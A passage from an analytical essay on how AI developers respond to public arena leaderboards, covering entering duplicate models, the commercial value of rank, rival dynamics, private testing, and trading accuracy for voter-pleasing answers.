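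Private testing makes this easier, but it isn't necessary. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) consider developers whose models are all equally good. With ten developers and one model each, every developer has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer publishes five copies, it has five of the 14 entries and a 36% chance. In simulations based on Arena's boards on 1 January 2026, adding a single copy moved some models up seven places or more. The gains were larger on boards with fewer votes per pair, such as Coding. Rivals doing the same would presumably cancel out some of the advantage.

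The number of entries therefore means something different in an arena than on Kaggle, where more submissions usually mean more work. Publishing a ranking might lead developers to enter more models in an arena, but some of the extra models would only be more chances to get a high score by luck. Singh and colleagues found that developers with more public models tended to have higher top scores. That could reflect this kind of luck, but strong companies may also release more models.

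Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models in advance, and that no model score higher than one its developer ranked above it. A developer with two identical copies of a model would have to guess which would be luckier, so the second copy would bring almost no advantage. If Arena adopted this rule, a developer's record would be more like a game player's.

### What a high rank is worth

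Most of the players had little to lose except pride, whereas developers have to think about customers, investors and press coverage. Hays and colleagues cite examples of consumers, investors and technology companies treating arena rankings as a credible sign of quality, but it is much harder to find out how much money a high rank brings in.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) has the best available data on customers. It matches Arena scores with usage on OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader accounted for 70% of the tokens processed. However, that band is wide. A model at the bottom of it would win about 30% of its battles with the leader, and in November 2026 the band would have included the much cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

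The 70% figure therefore suggests that few customers use models that are far behind, but it doesn't show that first place is worth more than fifth. Usage also became less concentrated. Raman and colleagues calculated an "effective number" of developers, which is how many equally popular developers would produce the same concentration. It grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026, which would be surprising if most customers picked the top-ranked model.

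*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier work reporting a correlation between leaderboard rank and commercial adoption. But better models would rank higher and attract more customers even if no customer looked at a leaderboard.

Investors react to new models, though not necessarily to their rank. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares shares that tend to move with AI news to shares that don't. Over the three trading days surrounding a release, the AI-sensitive shares outperformed the others by about 1.1% for 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and by about 0.3% for 36 releases by other companies. This suggests that investors respond more to releases from leading companies, but the study groups releases by company, not by arena rank, and the returns cover AI-related shares in general.

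A single release can move prices much further. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) covers two Chinese models, R1 and Kimi K3. Shares in Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, fell 35.1% around the release of Kimi K3. After R1 came out on 20 January 2025, prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, once adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. Outside evaluations may therefore matter to investors, but investors were also reacting to how cheaply DeepSeek said it had trained R1. Other important news also came out around both releases.

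LMArena's $1.7 billion valuation was nearly triple the one from its seed round, announced in May 2025, according to Roof and Drew in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. Investors evidently expect companies to keep paying for evaluations, but the valuation does not show how much a company earns by ranking first.

Researchers could better test whether rank itself attracts customers by studying pairs of models with nearly equal scores that swap places. Chance decides many of these swaps, so a jump in usage for the model that moved up would be good evidence that it does.

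Even without a figure, the stakes for developers are probably high enough to change how some results apply to arenas. The Mechanical Turk workers who learned their rank could quit freely. A developer with customers will keep building models after a bad result, although it may stop mentioning the arena in its announcements. Developers should therefore drop out less often than those workers, but respond more strongly in ways that improve their visible rank, including by changing what they optimise for.

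### A few firms that watch each other

Quantum Moves had thousands of players who were strangers, whereas three companies held all of the top fifteen places on Arena's Text board in November 2026. An average response is much less informative in a group this small, because one company's strategy can outweigh everyone else's. Each company can also react to what a particular rival does.

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) shows mathematically that this kind of competition may never reach a stable outcome. In its model, a developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of training specifically for the test. Suppose, for example, that first place is worth 10, second place is worth nothing and each extra point of score costs 1. Developer A starts two points ahead of developer B and wins ties.

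If neither spends anything, B can take the lead by spending 3. A can take it back by spending 1, B can then raise its spending to 4, and the two can keep outbidding each other this way. Once A is spending 8, B would have to spend 11 to win a prize worth 10, so it gives up. With B spending nothing, A has no reason to spend anything either, which gives B a reason to start again. Whatever the two spend, at least one of them could do better by changing its spending.

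Chen and colleagues suggest training every model on the same test-specific data before scoring it. In one case study, after 3,000 steps of this training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. Arena would struggle to do this because it can't retrain models that companies keep on their own servers.

Raman and colleagues assume that developers care about their share of wins rather than their exact rank. A small improvement then brings a small reward, and competition can stabilise if the returns to extra investment diminish enough. The two models differ mainly in whether a one-point lead is worth much more than a tie. If press coverage goes mostly to whoever is first, the endless race is the more realistic prediction near the top.

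Arena's history shows that developers do catch up with each other. Raman and colleagues examined 106 times when one of 12 developers replaced its highest-rated model. The new model improved by an extra 4.8 points in a category, such as coding or creative writing, for every 10 points by which the old one had trailed the best rival in that category. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%.

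Raman and colleagues don't claim that the leaderboard caused the pattern. Developers may have been responding to the ranking, but fixing a weakness is also easier than extending a strength, and developers pick up rivals' methods. The researchers corrected for noise in the votes, but a model that really is unusually weak for its developer will often be followed by a more typical one, whether or not there is a leaderboard.

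They also found that developers kept some of their strengths and weaknesses. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of the expected score in every quarter. Cohere, for example, consistently scored higher than expected in creative writing. A shared leaderboard has evidently not made every company aim for the same mix of abilities, or at least not all of them have achieved it.

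Findings about crowds of strangers should apply less near the top of an arena, but findings about known rivals should still apply. On one contest platform, facing familiar rivals helped skilled programmers and harmed less skilled ones. The leading AI companies are more like the skilled programmers, so rivalry will probably increase their effort, but it may not do so for companies that are falling behind.

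### No final round

Unlike the ten-round laboratory contests, an arena has no last round, so a developer that can't take first place this month can try again with its next model. Developers should therefore give up for lack of time much less often.

First place on Arena also remains attainable. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Quantum Moves boards kept all earlier high scores, which made the top places hard to reach, and cite studies in which leaderboards worked best over short periods while a top place was attainable. Arena also keeps old models on the board, but new ones regularly overtake them, as happened to Claude Fable 5. For a developer, Arena is more like a series of short contests, each bringing the winner brief publicity, than one long contest.

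The lack of an end also has a drawback. Developers in an arena can spend years learning what voters like, whereas a Kaggle entrant has only a few months to learn the quirks of one test. Customers might eventually notice that a highly ranked model is disappointing, but by then the company may have released another. Effort should hold up better than in a short contest, but a gradual change of aim is also more likely.

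### Press coverage and private scores

Press coverage works like a top-N board for readers who hear only about the first few places. A private test works more like a personalised board, because the developer learns where its unreleased model ranks among nearby rivals. Unlike a personalised board, the test also gives the developer conversations.

The table gives the most likely response to each, based on the experiments and the differences above.

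| Developer | When only the top few get coverage | When it has private test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Defends first place, but eases off if the lead looks safe | Checks whether its next model would stay ahead, and may hold it back until a rival catches up |
| Close follower | Works hard for a few extra points | Releases whichever variant would pass the leader |
| Far down the list | Ignores the overall ranking or looks for a smaller board to win | Compares itself with similar models and keeps improving, if it still cares about votes |

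The predictions about coverage have better support, because followers also tried harder than leaders in the laboratory contests with a public best score. Evidence on personalised boards is mixed. On MovieLens, members of larger boards were less likely to compare themselves with the leader, so a developer in 300th place probably focuses more on the developers ranked near it.

Smaller boards may prevent some of the discouragement at the bottom, because a company that is far behind on the main board may be a close follower on another. Hays and colleagues assume that developers value first place in categories such as cheap or open-weight models, as well as first place overall. This would help explain why OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025 that were clearly weaker than its best closed ones.

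A developer ranked close behind the leaders is the most likely to change what it optimises for. Coverage goes to the top places, so a small gain can bring a large reward, and the developer can use private scores to find which variant would achieve that gain. In games, neither a top-N leaderboard nor a personalised one provides both the reward and the information.

### Pleasing voters or improving accuracy

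Real scores can illustrate the choice a close follower faces. Cherry Studio's *Model Rankings* (2026), a copy of Arena's board from 11 February, lists two settings of Claude Opus 4.6 at the top with 1,505 ±10 and 1,503 ±9, and Gemini 3 Pro third with 1,486 ±4.

Suppose another developer has an unreleased model with a true score of 1,500 and time for one more change. Making the answers longer and friendlier would add 10 points, while reducing factual errors would add only three, because voters rarely check facts. (Both gains are invented for the example.) After about 3,700 votes, the new model's score would have an interval of about ±10. If the leader's score stays at 1,505, the new model's chances of coming first are roughly as follows.

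| Change | True score | Chance of first place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 16% |
| Longer, friendlier answers | 1,510 | 84% |
| Fewer factual errors | 1,503 | 35% |

If people notice only the top place, the friendlier version has a 49-point advantage in the chance of getting that attention. The developer would do better to choose accuracy only if:

extra value of accuracy to customers > 0.49 × value of first place

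Accuracy would have to be worth about half as much as first place, which is a lot for an improvement that many customers won't notice right away.

Now suppose readers look at the intervals. If the measured scores match the true ones, the friendlier version would score 1,510 ±10 and the more accurate version 1,503 ±10. Under Arena's rule, either version could plausibly rank anywhere from first to third. The seven-point difference corresponds to a 51% win rate for the friendlier version against the more accurate one. The developer would then gain almost no reputation from choosing the friendlier version, so it could decide based on what its customers need.

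Reporting by category could also reward accuracy separately, but only where voters can recognise a right answer. If a tenth of the votes are about mathematics, the more accurate version's interval in mathematics would be about ±32 points at launch, far too wide to reveal a 20-point gain. Narrowing it to ±10 would take about 37,000 votes across all categories. Reporting intervals would immediately remove much of the reward for pleasing voters, but the reward for accuracy might take months to appear.

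Separate categories also give developers more results to choose from when they advertise. Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), a copy of the board from that June, shows an xAI model third in the main ranking and eighth with style control. At least five models shared third place, with scores from 1,419 to 1,427. A company could advertise whichever rank looked better, and with enough categories its model would probably come first in one by luck.

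As long as Arena sorts models by exact score, the press can still report a single winner. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) propose correcting scores for the luck in reaching a given rank. They also propose publishing groups of similar models and each model's range of plausible ranks next to the raw ranking. They designed this for benchmarks with fixed tasks, but the same format would suit an arena. It would change developers' incentives only if journalists and customers paid attention to the groups.

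In Qiu and colleagues' model, larger rewards for the top places lead to more creative work. This seems to be the opposite conclusion, but creative work in their model raises a capable entrant's score, whereas accuracy in this example barely affects the votes. If voters noticed errors and the more accurate version gained 12 points instead of three, it would have a better than 90% chance of coming first. The developer would then choose accuracy even if nobody looked beyond the top place.
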